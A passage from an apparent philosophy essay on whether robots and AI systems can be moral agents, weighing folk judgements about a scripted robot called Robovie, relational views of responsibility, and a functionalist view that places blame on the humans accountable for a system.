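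Even on a behavioural reading, which considers only appearances, the conditions of moral agency depend on how a well-informed observer would describe the robot, and most participants in these experiments were not well informed. The students who accused Robovie of cheating did attribute a bad intention to it, but this does not meet Sullins's condition, because anyone who knew about the operator and the script had a simpler explanation for its behaviour.

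People's judgements are better evidence of what they mean by "responsible". Himma and Véliz think that a moral agent must be able to feel. Ladak's participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock, but gave it about as much moral agency as a cat. This suggests that the ordinary idea of moral agency does not strictly require feeling, which gives Semler some support. But the AI systems that seemed to feel more also received higher moral agency scores, and the effect was about as large as that of perceived planning and self-control, so people still seem to treat feeling as relevant. Véliz could accept that people think this way and reply that they are wrong.

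### Giving people's practices more weight

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to establish the facts about a robot before deciding how to treat it. Relational views of moral standing, which David Gunkel has defended, mostly concern whether people can wrong a robot, but they can also be applied to whether a robot can do wrong. Part of being a moral agent might be that others make demands of you, hear your excuses and accept or reject them. The students who argued with Robovie had begun to treat it this way.

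Treating children as responsible plausibly helps them become responsible. Parents tell a three-year-old to apologise long before she fully understands why, and this helps because she can learn from it. A robot that learned from people's complaints might develop in a similar way. Robovie could not learn from them, because its script fixed the student's score before the student arrived.

Practices of blame also include ways of correcting mistakes. If the researchers had told a student about the operator, the student would probably have stopped blaming Robovie and perhaps started blaming the researchers. A relational author can sensibly reply that only blame that people would maintain after such discoveries counts, but then the robot's responsibility depends on facts that people can discover about it. This brings back the questions about autonomy, intention and understanding that the approach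 was supposed to avoid.

*Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) discusses a view it calls functionalist, which holds that some existing AI systems should count as moral agents because counting them as such benefits the people their actions affect. Despite its name, the view is not about what makes a state of mind a belief or an intention. It assigns praise and blame, along with any rewards or sanctions, to the humans who are causally accountable for what a system does, whether or not they intended it. The chapter analyses psychological experiments and finds that this view fits ordinary people's judgements closely.

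In the scavenger hunt, the view would place the blame on the researchers who caused the false score, which is an attractive result. But it leaves little for the robot to be responsible for. The robot would be a moral agent only in something like Floridi and Sanders's sense.

The fit with people's judgements is useful for designing compensation rules, since people are more likely to accept rules that match their sense of who should pay. The fit is a weaker argument for blame, because it would be unfair to condemn an engineer who took every reasonable precaution as if she had meant to hurt someone. If most people were willing to condemn her, that would be a reason to protect her from them.
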